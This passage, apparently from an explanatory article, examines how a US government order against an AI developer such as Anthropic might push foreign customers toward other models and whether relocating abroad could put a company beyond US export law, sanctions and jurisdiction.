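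Using this power gives foreign customers a reason to stop relying on American models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every system that relied on a frontier model and prepare to switch it to another. Foreign customers who choose a French model or a Chinese open-weight one would not lose access under the next order to an American company. If many do so, American developers will earn less abroad, and Washington will control a smaller share of the models that people use.

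### What would it take to leave?

An office in Vienna would not have protected Anthropic. US export law counts any company organised outside the United States as foreign, so an Austrian subsidiary would have lost access to the models along with everyone else. If Anthropic had made an Austrian company its parent, that company would have needed a licence to receive the weights. European investors buying a large stake might also have needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies.

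To escape such an order, a developer would have to move its weights, code and key staff out of the country before the government acted. It could not easily do this in secret, because moving hundreds of specialists takes months. The Commerce Department can send a letter in an afternoon, so it could act before the move was finished.

American employees would remain subject to American law even after they moved. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and permanent residents, whoever employed them, to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Congress could apply a similar rule to Americans who train frontier models abroad without a safety assessment. It would affect a relocated company for as long as the company depended on American researchers.

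A company's new host country could forbid it to obey Washington. Since 1996 the EU has had a "blocking statute" that prohibits European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. But when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies such as Total left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in America. A relocated AI developer would probably also obey Washington if it still needed American chips and cloud services, whose suppliers Washington can also control.

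If Anthropic moved to Austria, it would probably need American customers, who provided about two thirds of its revenue in 2025, so it would still face any American rule on sales. A stock market listing can also give a government jurisdiction over a foreign company. The German company Siemens paid American authorities $800 million in a bribery case in 2008, and the authorities had jurisdiction partly because its shares traded in New York.

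Founding a new company abroad is easier than moving an existing one. In 2023, three researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris. A company like this has no American weights to export and no American parent. It starts with less money and computing power than established developers, but its home government has good reason to support it. A strict mandate based on nationality may therefore bind today's large American developers while encouraging some of their researchers to found new companies abroad.
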